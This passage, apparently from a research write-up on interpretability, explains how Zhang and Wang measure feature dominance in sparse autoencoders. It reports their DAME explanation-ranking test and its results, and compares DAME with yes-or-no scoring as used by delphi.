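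As a definition of the goal this is reasonable, but nobody has a list of a language model's concepts to check it against. The measurements are more useful. Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation,

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

where *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the activation of feature *i*. In the median SAE, the ten features that fire most often account for 7.8% of the activation, although the SAE has thousands of features. Zhang and Wang sort features into four groups by average dominance and test each group separately.

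In their test, called DAME, a language model reads the explanation and tries to rank three texts that activate the feature at low, medium and high levels. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the model got 61.8% of the orders right for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. This difference is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven SAE designs, including JumpReLU, the design of Google's public Gemma SAEs. The evidence of duplication is stronger. In the median SAE, features in the dominant quarter have 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (features with similar decoder directions) as the average active feature.

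Zhang and Wang also argue that a yes-or-no test can't check a rare feature, because a random sample of text may never activate it. Delphi avoids this problem by including activating examples in every test. Their other criticism, that yes-or-no scoring ignores how strongly a feature activates, does apply to delphi. They created 80 artificial features and, for each, a false explanation that swaps the high and medium activations. DAME scored the true explanation higher for all 80 features, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22, because both explanations predict activity in the same places.
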